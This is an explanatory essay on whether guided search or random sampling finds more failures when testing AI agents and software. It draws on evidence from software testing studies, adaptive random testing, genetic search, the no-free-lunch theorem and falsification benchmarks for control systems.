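# Guided search versus random sampling for finding failures in AI agents

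## The search problem and its terms

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, observing the result of each before choosing the next. Many current agents consist of a large language model and a set of tools it can call, such as a database query, a file editor or a web browser. Such an agent can do well on a standard task and still fail when a tool responds slowly or a file is in an unexpected folder. Testers try to find these failures before users do by running the agent under many conditions and recording which runs go wrong. The conditions combine into far more cases than anyone can run, so testers have to choose which to try. Random sampling draws cases independently from a fixed distribution, while guided search uses the results of earlier runs to pick the next case. Software engineers have argued for decades over which method finds more failures for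 the same money, and researchers who test AI agents now face the same question.

### A running example

Suppose an agent reads a month of sales records through a database tool, adds them up and saves a report. The tester can vary three things: how long the tool takes to answer, whether its answers are malformed (for example, cut off mid-record), and how the files are laid out on disk. A *configuration* is one choice for each of the three. A 30-second delay, intact answers and sales files split over two folders make one configuration, and changing the delay to 31 seconds makes another. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way for agents that park cars, balance a simulated body or drive, where a configuration is a parking layout, a starting posture or the shape of a road.

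Existing test tools offer similar settings. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a software layer that can pause a tool call, report the tool as missing or return a malformed output. The practice comes from chaos engineering, in which Netflix deliberately caused failures in its production systems to check that the service survived them. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies chaos engineering to language-model agents.

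The *oracle* decides after each run whether the agent failed. Here it can be a short script that checks that the report exists and that its total is right. Oracles can be wrong, causing the search to collect false alarms or miss real failures. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by admitting a test only if a reference solution passes its checker and an agent that does nothing fails it. A separate reviewing agent then looks for shortcuts and for requirements that the checker misses.

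The last term is the *budget*, for example 200 runs. Counting runs is fair only if every method uses about the same amount of computation per run, and a search that asks a language model for its next move uses extra computation to do so. Huang and colleagues therefore count building and validating tests toward the budget, as well as running them. The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of methods. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens, though it studied searches for good solutions in mathematics and system optimisation, not searches for failures.

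The *failure rate* is the probability that the agent fails on a configuration drawn from a stated random distribution. The *hit rate* is the share of a method's test runs that end in failure. When configurations are sampled at random from the stated distribution, the two differ only by chance. A guided search tries to raise its hit rate far above the failure rate, so 60 failures in 200 guided runs do not mean that the agent's failure rate is 30%. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes importance sampling, which can estimate the failure rate from the results of a guided search. It weights each failure by the ratio of the configuration's probability under the stated distribution to its probability under the search. The estimate is unbiased if the tester knows this ratio, but many guided searches cannot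 supply it.

### Three meanings of "random"

A failure rate can only be interpreted if we know the distribution the tests were sampled from, and the literature uses "random" for at least three kinds of distribution. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (Gaudel, Lassaigne and colleagues, 2013) sorts random test methods by the information they use: the range of possible inputs, an estimate of how often each input occurs in use, or some knowledge of how the system behaves.

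Suppose the report-writing agent's only defect is that it gives up and saves an empty report whenever the database takes longer than 49 seconds. A tester who draws delays uniformly between 0 and 50 seconds will see it fail in 2% of runs. If the production database is that slow only once in 10,000 runs, a tester who samples from realistic delays will see it fail in 0.01% of runs. An engineer who has read the code and noticed the time limit might draw delays only between 48 and 50 seconds, and then half the runs fail. The range of the uniform draw is also a choice, and extending it to 500 seconds raises the failure rate to about 90% without any change to the agent.

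Realistic distributions are hard to obtain. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built one for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source repositories, used a language model to classify the faults that users reported, and set the mix of injected faults to match. Explicit error messages that recur on every call make up 65.6% of the mix, while delays and missing answers together make up less than 10%. The mix reflects how often people report each kind of fault, not how often tools fail in operation. Persistent faults are easier to reproduce and so get more reports, which is why Iannillo and colleagues call the mix a stress profile. When they injected these faults, the average task score of the agents they tested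 fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Whether a stated probability applies to each step or to the whole task also matters. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects a fault at each eligible tool step with a set intensity between 0 and 0.5. If that intensity is a 10% chance at each step, independent of the others, a task with two eligible steps meets at least one fault 19% of the time and a task with ten meets one 65% of the time. Long tasks will look fragile simply because they have more steps where a fault can be injected.

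A *generator* is any program or model that produces candidate configurations. The engineer who drew delays between 48 and 50 seconds was using an informed one. The knowledge built into a generator can matter a lot. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) gives the example of a compiler's type checker with code that runs only when a test program defines a class that inherits from another and overrides one of its methods. Programs assembled at random from the grammar almost never do this, but a generator can be written to include this pattern. A language model can also serve as a generator. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) described an agent to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it for 10,000 configurations in which the agent would probably fail.

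Guided search uses the results of earlier runs to choose later tests. An informed generator may contain everything the tester knew before the first run and still count as random sampling, provided no result changes the later draws. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an engineer who rewrites the generator after reading a batch of failures has begun to guide the search by hand.

### How far random sampling gets

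Random sampling has a property that few guided methods share: its performance follows from a single number. Let *p* be the failure rate. One run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Let *W* be the expected number of runs up to and including the first failure. The tester always makes one run. With probability 1 − *p* that run passes, and the expected number of further runs is again *W*. So *W* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*W*, which gives *W* = 1/*p*.

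The average number of runs to the first failure is a poor basis for deciding how many runs to do. At *p* = 2% the average is 50, but a tester who stops after 50 runs has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the number of runs *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is close to 3/*p* for small *p*.

| Failure rate | Expected wait (runs) | Runs for a 95% chance of a failure | Chance of a failure within 200 runs |
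|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 50 | 149 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29,956 | 2% |

A tester with a budget of 200 runs will almost certainly find the 49-second defect by drawing delays uniformly, but will almost certainly miss it if they sample realistic delays.

Software testers call the chance of at least one failure the P-measure, the expected number of failures (*np* for random sampling) the E-measure, and the expected number of runs up to the first failure the F-measure (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, 2019). According to *VPP-ART* (2021), the P-measure and E-measure suit a fixed number of tests, while the F-measure suits a tester who stops to repair the first failure. A high E-measure can mislead because many of the failures may share one cause.

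The formula assumes independent draws. An agent built on a language model can pass in one run and fail in another with the same configuration, so the failure rate averages over the agent's own randomness as well as over configurations. The formula still holds if every run uses a freshly drawn configuration, but repeated runs of the same configuration are not independent draws. Huang and colleagues run the agent three times in each environment, which helps catch intermittent failures but would limit a 200-run budget to 66 environments.

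If 149 independent runs randomly sampled from a distribution all pass, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under that distribution is below 2%. A guided search that finds no failures does not support such a claim by itself.

Xu and colleagues tested a parking agent that failed on about 1.4% of the configurations they re-ran from its training log. At that rate, 50 random runs should produce 0.7 failures, which is close to the 0.5 new failures their random baseline averaged. Their best guided search averaged 14.5 in 50 runs, a hit rate of 29%. Random sampling at a 1.4% failure rate would need about 1,000 runs to find as many. However, the guided search started from failures recorded during the agent's training and used a predictive model up to 5,000 times for each configuration it proposed.

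### How guided searches choose the next run

A pass/fail oracle gives a search little guidance while every run passes. Most guided methods therefore add a *fitness*, a score for how close a run came to failure. For software tests, *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing* (Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues, 2023) defines fitness as the distance between a test and its target, such as a branch of the program that no test has yet reached. In tests of aircraft collision avoidance, a natural choice is the smallest distance between the two aircraft during the run.

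Corso and colleagues formalize the idea with a cost *c*(*x*), which scores the conditions *x* of a run and falls below a threshold exactly when the run violates a stated requirement. Finding a violation, which engineers call *falsification*, then means minimizing *c*(*x*).

For the report-writing agent, the score could be the number of seconds left before it gives up. Delays of 10 and 40 seconds both pass, but the 40-second run is closer to failing, and a search that keeps increasing the delay soon crosses 49 seconds. If the agent instead fails only when a customer's name contains an apostrophe, every other name produces a perfect report. No passing run is closer to failing than another, so the score can't guide the search. Much of the disagreement over guided search is about which of these two cases real failures resemble.

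Evolutionary search keeps a population of configurations and discards those furthest from failure. It replaces them by combining pairs of survivors and making small random changes, then runs the new generation.

Surrogate-assisted search trains a model, the *surrogate*, to predict a run's outcome with much less compute than the run itself takes. The search can then score thousands of candidates with the surrogate and do real runs only for the most promising. In one variant that Xu and colleagues tested, the surrogate ranks 3,000 candidates and the simulator runs the top 50.

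Tree search suits configurations that unfold over time, such as a sequence of tool responses. It builds the sequence one step at a time, estimates the value of each partial sequence by playing it out to the end, and returns most often to the branches that brought the agent closest to failure.

Reinforcement learning trains a second agent as an adversary. The adversary observes the state of the environment, picks the next disturbance and receives a reward when the agent under test moves towards failure. Corso and colleagues note that this method handles long runs and randomness in the environment well, but training the adversary can take a great many runs.

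*Fuzzing* means testing a program with large numbers of generated or mutated inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing does not need a measure of how close an input is to causing a failure. As Vikram describes it, the fuzzer picks an input from a saved pool, alters it at random and runs the program while recording which branches of the code execute. If the altered input reaches a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the pool; otherwise it discards it. The hope is that the newly reached code will contain bugs. For an agent, a new sequence of tool calls might serve as the equivalent of a new branch.

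Language models can also direct the search by proposing tests and reading the results. In Huang and colleagues' system, a model analyzes the record of a failed run and identifies a probable cause, such as the agent computing a total but never saving the file. It then builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the context. For example, a CSV analysis might become a database query whose result must be saved as a JSON file. If there are at least three new tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them, the system classifies it as a recurring fault in the agent. If the error never recurs, the system classifies it as specific to the original task.

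### Three positions

Defenders of random sampling hold that it is usually enough, because most systems under test fail often enough for independent draws to find failures quickly, without the overhead of guidance. Advocates of guided search answer that guidance helps when failures are rare and runs are expensive, since random sampling may then exhaust the budget before it finds a failure. Others, including Vikram, argue that a good test generator matters more than feedback, and that guidance adds little once the generator contains enough knowledge of the system.

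## The case for random sampling: evidence from software testing

Glenford Myers, in the textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), called random-input testing "probably the poorest methodology of all". Defenders of random sampling answer that a random test takes almost no effort to produce, so a tester can run a great many, and that the method doesn't rely on a theory of where the bugs are, which could be wrong. A cleverer method may need fewer tests but still find fewer faults in the same time because it spends too long choosing them. Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, therefore wants to judge a testing strategy by how many faults it finds in a given time. Bertrand Meyer's group at ETH in Zurich works on AutoTest, which feeds random inputs to programs whose code states what each routine must achieve. AutoTest uses those statements as the oracle, so nobody has to write tests or check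 results by hand.

### Random against partition testing

The first serious alternative to random sampling was partition testing. The tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should handle alike and takes at least one test from each. For the report-writing agent, one group might hold slow, malformed answers and another fast, intact ones. Partition testing and guided search rest on a similar hope that thinking about the program will work better than choosing tests at random, but in partition testing no result changes which tests are chosen later.

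In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing in simulations and experiments. According to *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001), partition testing found faults slightly more often for the same number of tests, but the margin was so small that random testing would probably take less effort per fault if dividing up the inputs took much work. Many researchers found this hard to believe, and several repeated the comparison and got similar results.

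A simple model explains it. Let *p* again be the failure rate, here the share of all inputs that fail. The tester splits the inputs into *k* groups that don't overlap. Group *i* has its own failure rate *p*ᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ tests, drawn uniformly and independently from within the group. Both methods get the same total of *n* tests. The chance of at least one failure is still 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* for random sampling, while for partition testing it is

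1 − (1 − *p*₁)^*n*₁ × (1 − *p*₂)^*n*₂ × … × (1 − *p*ₖ)^*n*ₖ.

If ten of 1,000 configurations fail, ten random runs have a 9.6% chance of finding a failure. Suppose a tester divides the configurations into ten groups of 100 and happens to put all ten failures in the same group. One random run per group then has a 10% chance of finding a failure. This improves on random sampling by less than half a percentage point, because nine of the ten runs go to groups without failures.

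The gain is large only when one group contains the failures and little else. If the tester correctly suspects the ten failing configurations and puts them in their own group, a single run from that group is certain to fail. A bad split can also reduce the chance of finding a failure, which drops to 1.1% if all ten failures are in a group of 900 that gets one run while nine small groups share the other 100 configurations.

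Partitioning is safe when each group gets a number of tests in proportion to its size. The probability that every test passes is then the *n*th power of a weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates, whereas for random sampling it is the *n*th power of their weighted arithmetic mean. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean, so proportional partitioning is at least as likely as random sampling to find a failure, wherever the failures lie. Chen and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, it is the only form of partitioning with this guarantee. The benefit is modest, because the expected number of failures is still *np*, the same as for random sampling, and the method only makes it a little less likely that a whole batch of tests finds nothing.

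Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, wrote that partitioning helps only when the tester draws the groups narrowly around expected failures and those failures have a good chance of occurring. They concluded that partition testing as usually practiced has little value for gaining confidence from tests that pass. Partitioning is therefore useful when the tester has a good guess about the defect, but splitting the inputs by feature merely because the specification lists features is unlikely to help much. Finding good groups also takes time, and *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how much time this analysis can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

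### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing (ART) uses more general knowledge, namely the shape of the region where a program fails. *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Leung and Mak, 2004) started from a finding that the success of partition testing depends on both the number of failing inputs and their geometric pattern.

The taxonomic review by Chen and colleagues lists half a dozen studies in which failing inputs tended to lie next to each other, and gives small programs that show why. If a programmer writes *y* ≤ 0 instead of *y* ≤ 1, the program fails along a thin strip of inputs. A wrong formula that runs only when both inputs are between 0 and 10 produces a solid block of failures. If the wrong formula runs only when both inputs are multiples of four, the failures are isolated points. Blocks and strips seem to be more common than points. If failures lie together, passes do too,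 so a test right next to one that passed is probably wasted.

ART therefore spreads its tests out. The basic version works like this:

1. Draw one test at random and run it.
2. If it passes, draw a fixed number of new candidates at random, usually ten, without running them.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, discard the others, and go back to step 2 until a test fails.

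Suppose the report-writing agent has passed with delays of 12 and 30 seconds, and the next three candidates are delays of 10, 20 and 44 seconds. Their distances to the nearest earlier test are 2, 8 and 14 seconds, so ART runs the farthest, the 44-second delay. ART is a mild form of guided search because it uses the delays that have passed to choose the next test, but it doesn't measure how close any run came to failure.

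In its inventors' experiments on 12 published numerical programs with deliberately inserted errors, ART needed up to about 50% fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure. However, ART has to calculate distances to choose each test. With ten candidates, the hundredth test takes 990 distance calculations and the ten-thousandth nearly 100,000, so the total grows with the square of the number of tests. If ART halves the number of tests needed at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it runs about 5,000 tests instead of 10,000 but makes about 125 million distance calculations, or 25,000 for every test it saves. That is far too much computation to save one run of a small numerical function that takes microseconds, but well worth it to save one run of an agent that takes a minute.

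*Adaptive random testing: an illusion of effectiveness?* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) compared ART with random testing on 3,727 mutants, which are faulty programs made by systematically introducing errors into working code. The experiments ran nearly ten trillion tests. Counting the time spent on distance calculations, ART was highly inefficient even on trivial problems. On a standard textbook program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while ART took prohibitively long. When the paper ignored this overhead and compared how often each method found at least one failure in a small, fixed number of tests, ART did only slightly better.

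Arcuri and Briand also complained that earlier studies had relied on simulations, or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020), written by researchers sympathetic to the method, later supported much of this criticism. It found 70 papers that simulated failures. In more than half, the lowest failure rate was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and only one paper went as low as 1 in 100,000. The survey counts Arcuri and Briand's experiments among the very few with rates below one in a million. High failure rates make adaptive random testing (ART) look better because the search ends before it needs many distance calculations, but random sampling also finishes quickly at those rates. At a failure rate of one in a million, an ART search that needed half as many tests as random sampling would still have to run 500,000 tests and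 calculate over a trillion distances.

### The reply from ART's defenders

One of the papers that Arcuri and Briand criticized came from Meyer's group, which had extended ART to object-oriented programs under the name ARTOO. ARTOO measures the distance between two objects by comparing their types, the values stored in them and, recursively, the objects they refer to. It usually needed far fewer tests than random testing but took on average 1.6 times as long to find the first fault. Meyer objects that the paper reported this openly, in bold type, but accepts that total time is what counts and that the group should have followed its own advice. According to the survey, ARTOO needed between 21% and 94% fewer tests on the eight library classes in that study, but it was slower on six of them and took about eleven times as long on one.

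Meyer objects to the use of mutants because automatic changes to code imitate typing errors well, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, whereas interesting faults come from mistakes in the programmer's reasoning. He bases this on experience and says he knows of no good studies of it. The objection is reasonable for any result that depends on where failures lie, but it does little to support ART. Calculating distances takes the same amount of computation whether a fault is real or artificial, and much of the evidence for ART has the same weakness. By the end of 2017, more than 55 ART studies had used artificial faults and only 12 had used real ones.

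The better defense of adaptive random testing (ART) is that it suits slow programs. Huang and colleagues say in their survey that replacing random testing with ART makes sense if choosing a test takes considerably less time than setting it up and running it, and that otherwise random testing may be more appropriate. They cite one study in which ART cut the time to the first failure by 65% to 99% on six object-oriented programs, although the faults had been inserted by hand. Few researchers have checked whether ART saves time. Of 131 papers with empirical results, 73% counted the tests needed to reach the first failure, and only about 8% measured the time.

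Defenders have also reduced the computation the method needs. One variant, forgetting, drops some of the earlier tests from the comparison. Another, mirroring, runs the procedure in one part of the input space and copies each chosen test to matching positions in the other parts. In *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2023) sort past tests into buckets so that tests close to each other usually share one. They then compare a candidate only with the tests in its own bucket, and accept a neighbor that is nearly the closest. In trials that included more than 30 real programs, their method was much more efficient than the original ART in every scenario and found faults about as well.

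ART still needs a useful definition of "far apart". It tends to lose its advantage as the number of input parameters rises, and most simulations have used four or fewer. For inputs that aren't numbers, an obvious measure of distance can mislead. Huang, Sun and colleagues give the example of a program that checks dates. The string "2019-01-3X" differs from "2019-01-31" by one character, but it is invalid and will probably trigger quite different code, while "1998-12-24" looks very different but takes the same path as any other valid date. File layouts and tool responses are more like these date strings than like a delay in seconds. So for testing agents, the overhead that outweighed ART's benefits on small programs hardly matters, and the harder problem is finding a useful measure of distance.

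### Genetic search and flat landscapes

ART spreads tests out without measuring how close any of them came to the target. Genetic search uses that measurement, which might make it much more effective. Shamshiri, Rojas and colleagues (2018) tested this on ordinary Java code in *Random or Evolutionary Search for Object-Oriented Test Suite Generation?* They sampled 1,000 classes from 110 open-source projects, and 975 of the classes were usable. A tool called EvoSuite spent two minutes generating tests for each class, and they repeated everything 100 times. The aim was branch coverage, the share of true and false outcomes of the code's conditions that the tests exercise. Branch coverage isn't the same as finding failures, but a test can't expose a fault in code it never runs.

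Genetic search covered 69.10% of branches on average and random search 68.76%. A second evolutionary algorithm, modeled on chemical reactions, scored between the two. Genetic and random search did not differ significantly on 78% of the classes. Both methods ran inside the same tool and could use *seeding*, which collects constants and strings from the code under test and reuses them as inputs. Without seeding, random search covered only 65.22%. Giving random search this knowledge of the program therefore raised coverage about ten times as much as replacing it with genetic search did.

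The reason is the fitness function, the score that guides the search. If a branch runs only when *a* equals 1, EvoSuite scores a test by the difference between *a* and 1. A test with *a* = 5 beats one with *a* = 50, so the search can work its way toward the target. Shamshiri and colleagues call this a gradient branch. But programmers often store the result of the comparison in a true-or-false variable and test that variable later. Every wrong value of *a* then gets the same score, and the search can reach the target only by luck. The same is true of checks for whether an object exists or whether two variables refer to the same object. The report-writing agent's 49-second limit is like a gradient branch, while the apostrophe is like a branch without a gradient.

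Of the 11,632 branches that Shamshiri and colleagues classified by type, only 31% could even in principle offer a gradient. Genetic search used gradients where it found them, and covered about 11% more gradient branches than random search. On flat branches it covered about 8% fewer. Shamshiri and colleagues suspect this is because genetic search keeps altering the tests it already has, while random search keeps making new ones. If so, guidance is harmful on flat branches, because it keeps the search near tests that are no more promising than others.

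This is good evidence for the random-sampling position, but the averages make it look slightly stronger than it is. Many of the classes were too easy to show a difference between the methods, with random search covering 402 of them completely and genetic search 390. Other classes needed a database or web service that wasn't there, so no search could cover much of their code. The genetic algorithm also had a handicap in the main comparison, because it could lose a test that covered something new while improving its set of tests as a whole, whereas random search keeps every such test. An *archive* removes the handicap by saving these tests and letting the search concentrate on what isn't yet covered.

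| Setting | Classes where genetic search covered significantly more | Classes where random search covered significantly more |
|---|---|---|
| Two minutes | 114 | 103 |
| Ten minutes | 131 | 83 |
| With an archive | 163 | 75 |

With the archive, genetic search beats random search about twice as often as it loses to it, but the two still do not differ significantly on three quarters of the classes. Shamshiri and colleagues recommend random search for quick, shallow coverage and evolutionary search for the difficult branches that remain.

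Guided search has a clearer advantage on procedural programs, which tend to have longer functions with more parameters than object-oriented programs do. In earlier comparisons on procedural code, genetic search always outperformed random search. Random search covered a large share of the branches there too, but genetic search covered significantly more.

Mehrmand and Feldt (2011), in *A Factorial Experiment on Scalability of Search Based Software Testing*, also found genetic search ahead, on automatically generated Java programs. Genetic search reached 87.3% coverage and random testing 82.4% in programs with 25 branches, and 76.6% and 73.0% in programs with 100 branches. When the goal was to execute as many statements as possible, the difference was not significant. However, the genetic algorithm had a much larger budget. It had a population of 200 and ran for 10,000 generations, which allows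 up to two million evaluations, while random testing got 100,000 draws. Mehrmand and Feldt say that they did not consider time and cost. A defender of random sampling would reply that the comparison depends on both, and would want to see the results of two million random draws. Such weak comparisons were common in this literature. Wang, Suleiman and Alibasa (2025), in *Automated Unit Test Case Generation*, describe a 2010 review that found very few well-designed studies of search-based test generation.

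### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes invoke a mathematical result to argue that no search can beat random sampling in general. David Wolpert and William Macready proved this no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. Let *X* be a finite set of configurations and *Y* a finite set of possible scores, and consider every function *f* from *X* to *Y*, that is, every way of assigning scores to configurations. Take any two search algorithms *A* and *B* that never run the same configuration twice. Then for every number of runs *m* and every sequence of scores *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ,

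Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *f*, *m*, *B*),

where both sums run over all functions *f*. If we weight all functions equally, the two algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. They therefore tie on every measure that depends only on the scores seen, including the number of failures found.

To see why, suppose each configuration either passes or fails, and a search has already tried some of them. Of all the functions that agree with the results so far, exactly half assign a failure to any given untried configuration. Averaged over those functions, every untried configuration has a 50% chance of failing, so no rule for choosing the next one can improve the odds of finding a failure.

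The theorem is correct, but it averages over systems that are mostly unlike real programs. With 1,000 configurations, more than 99% of all pass/fail functions fail on between 45% and 55% of them, in no pattern, so finding failures doesn't require a search method. In real programs, failures are rarer and cluster, as the studies behind ART found. If the report-writing agent fails at a delay of 49.5 seconds, it will almost certainly fail at 49.6, whereas under the theorem's average the two results would be independent.

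Neelofar and colleagues draw the more careful lesson from the theorem that no single technique should be expected to win on every program. They note, for example, that random testing has done at least as well as more sophisticated search on container classes, such as lists and sets. The theorem doesn't favor random sampling either, because random sampling without repeats is one of the algorithms that tie.

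When failures cluster, earlier results help predict where others are, so a search that uses those results can find more failures than random sampling in the same number of runs. How much it gains depends on what it can observe. Once it has found one failure, it can look for more nearby. Until then, it needs a fitness that changes as it gets closer to a failure, and no such fitness was available for most of the branches in Shamshiri and colleagues' sample. The theorem also counts only runs and leaves out the effort of choosing them, which was the defenders' original point.

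## The case for guided search: evidence from control systems

Control systems suit guided search much better than the Java classes Shamshiri and colleagues tested, where most branches gave no indication of whether a search was getting closer to reaching them. A control system is software that steers a physical process, such as a car's automatic transmission, a pacemaker or the function that keeps a fighter jet from flying into the ground. Its requirements mostly concern quantities that change gradually, such as speed, altitude and pressure, so testers can usually measure how close a passing run came to failing.

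### Robustness

Engineers often write these requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured quantities may behave over time. One requirement on an automatic transmission is that the car's speed *v* stays below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The *robustness* ρ of a run is its smallest margin at any moment in that period:

ρ = min (120 − *v*(*t*)) for 0 ≤ *t* ≤ 20,

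which is 120 minus the highest speed. A run with a top speed of 95 has a robustness of 25, and one with a top speed of 118 has a robustness of 2. At 123 the robustness is −3, and the negative sign means that the run violated the requirement. A guided search uses robustness as its fitness and looks for throttle and brake inputs that drive it below zero.

Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, set out rules that give a single robustness value to any requirement built by combining inequalities with logical and temporal operators. "A and B" gets the smaller of the two robustness values, "A or B" gets the larger, and "not A" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

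The score can mislead when a requirement mixes units. Peltomäki and Porres give the example "the speed stays below 50 for ten seconds, or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute (rpm) within 30 seconds". If the car reaches a speed of 5 and the engine reaches 1,000 rpm, the speed part scores 45 and the engine part scores −1,700. The whole requirement gets the higher of the two, 45. Dividing 45 by the largest possible engine margin, 2,100, gives 0.02, which looks like a near miss although the car has barely moved. Dividing it by the largest possible speed margin, 50, gives 0.9. Peltomäki and Porres scale by the part that determined the score, which here is speed, so their result is 0.9.

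How much robustness helps a search depends on how many inputs have to be right at once. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same transmission as its running example. The car starts at rest, so the tester chooses only the throttle and brake. Testers commonly split 30 seconds into six segments and hold both pedals constant in each, so a configuration consists of twelve numbers. Suppose the car reaches 120 only if the throttle is in the top fifth of its range and the brake in the bottom fifth during each of the first four segments. Eight numbers then have to be right together, which happens on average once in 5⁸, or 390,625, runs of uniform random sampling.

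A search that uses robustness can get them right one at a time. If easing the brake in the third segment raises the top speed from 70 to 82, robustness falls from 50 to 38, so the search keeps the change and tries another. Random sampling counts both runs as passes and picks the next input without using either result. Real optimizers are more elaborate than this example. CMA-ES, a widely used evolutionary method, draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution toward the inputs with the lowest robustness.

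### Two comparisons with random sampling

In *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018) compared uniform random sampling, CMA-ES and their own tree search on seven requirements. Each method had 50 trials per requirement and at most 300 simulations per trial. The table gives the number of successful trials, with the average number of simulations in those trials in parentheses.

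| Requirement | Random | CMA-ES | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 30 s | 43 (107) | 50 (40) | 50 (9) |
| Speed above 30 whenever in third gear | 50 (41) | 50 (13) | 50 (33) |
| Speed above 40 whenever in fourth gear | 49 (67) | 6 (18) | 50 (23) |
| Speed not held between 50 and 60 from 10 s to 30 s | 19 (151) | 50 (145) | 50 (86) |
| Speed below 80 for 10 s, or engine above 4,500 rpm at some point | 36 (117) | 50 (97) | 50 (23) |
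| Speed below 50 for 10 s, or engine above 2,700 rpm at some point | 2 (118) | 49 (47) | 50 (48) |
| Fuel mixture settles after a sudden throttle change | 15 (129) | 41 (121) | 50 (4) |

Random sampling succeeded in 214 of 350 trials, CMA-ES in 296, and the tree search in all 350. The 2,700 rpm requirement shows the benefit of feedback most clearly. Few random inputs violate it, because the car has to pass 50 within ten seconds while the engine turns slowly throughout. CMA-ES can adjust the balance between speed and engine rpm in small steps.

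Guided search performed worse than random sampling on the fourth-gear requirement, as it did on the flat branches in Java code. Robustness for this requirement is infinite until the car reaches fourth gear, and CMA-ES found a violation in only 6 trials, compared with 49 for random sampling.

Peltomäki and Porres tested their own method, OGAN, which trains two neural networks during the search. One, the surrogate, predicts an input's robustness. The other turns random noise into inputs and is trained until the surrogate predicts a robustness near zero for them. OGAN then runs the system on a promising input, adds the result to its data and trains both networks afresh.

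One study compared OGAN, a guided search method, with random sampling on 14 requirements. Each method made 50 attempts to violate each requirement, with 300 runs per attempt. OGAN's first 75 runs were random and used the same seeds as the baseline, so the two methods could differ only in the last 225. OGAN succeeded in 528 of 700 attempts and random sampling in 228. On the 20-second speed limit, OGAN succeeded in 82% of attempts and random sampling in none. On ground-collision avoidance for an F-16 jet, the rates were 36% and zero. The methods performed about equally on three requirements, and neither ever violated a fourth.

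These results compare methods by number of simulations rather than by time, and OGAN spends much of its time on training. On the F-16 model, which takes only 0.08 seconds to simulate, an average OGAN attempt took 334 seconds, while 300 random runs took 25 seconds. Random sampling could have made about 4,000 runs in the time OGAN took. Peltomäki and Porres point out that the training time would matter much less if each simulation took minutes. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) also acknowledge that neural surrogates need considerable computation, and they offer a surrogate built from a decision tree that needs less.

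### The 2026 competition

Developers of falsification tools compare their tools each year in a friendly competition called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which included eight tools. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Participants run the tools on their own machines and submit the inputs that caused violations, and an organizer re-runs these inputs where the checking software supports the model. The contest has one version in which participants choose the shape of the input signals and another in which the rules fix it.

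The report includes a uniform random baseline. Its figures for the version with free input signals match those in Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, so the organizers seem to have reused them. This is reasonable because the benchmarks did not change.

With fixed input signals, random sampling found violations of 13 of the 16 requirements on two car models in all ten trials. One model is the transmission, and the other is a line of five cars in which the tester drives the first and the rest follow. The table compares random sampling with three of the tools on five of these requirements. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to choose inputs during the run, ForeSee combines tree search with CMA-ES, and ATheNA adds scores that engineers write by hand. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations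 in parentheses.

| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | ATheNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 0 |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (83) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (294) |
| Last two cars at least 15 apart at some moment in every 30 s | 10 (12) | 10 (4) | 0 | 10 (84) |
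| Last two cars at least 8 apart for 5 s in every 30 s | 0 | 8 (44) | 8 (523) | 1 (557) |

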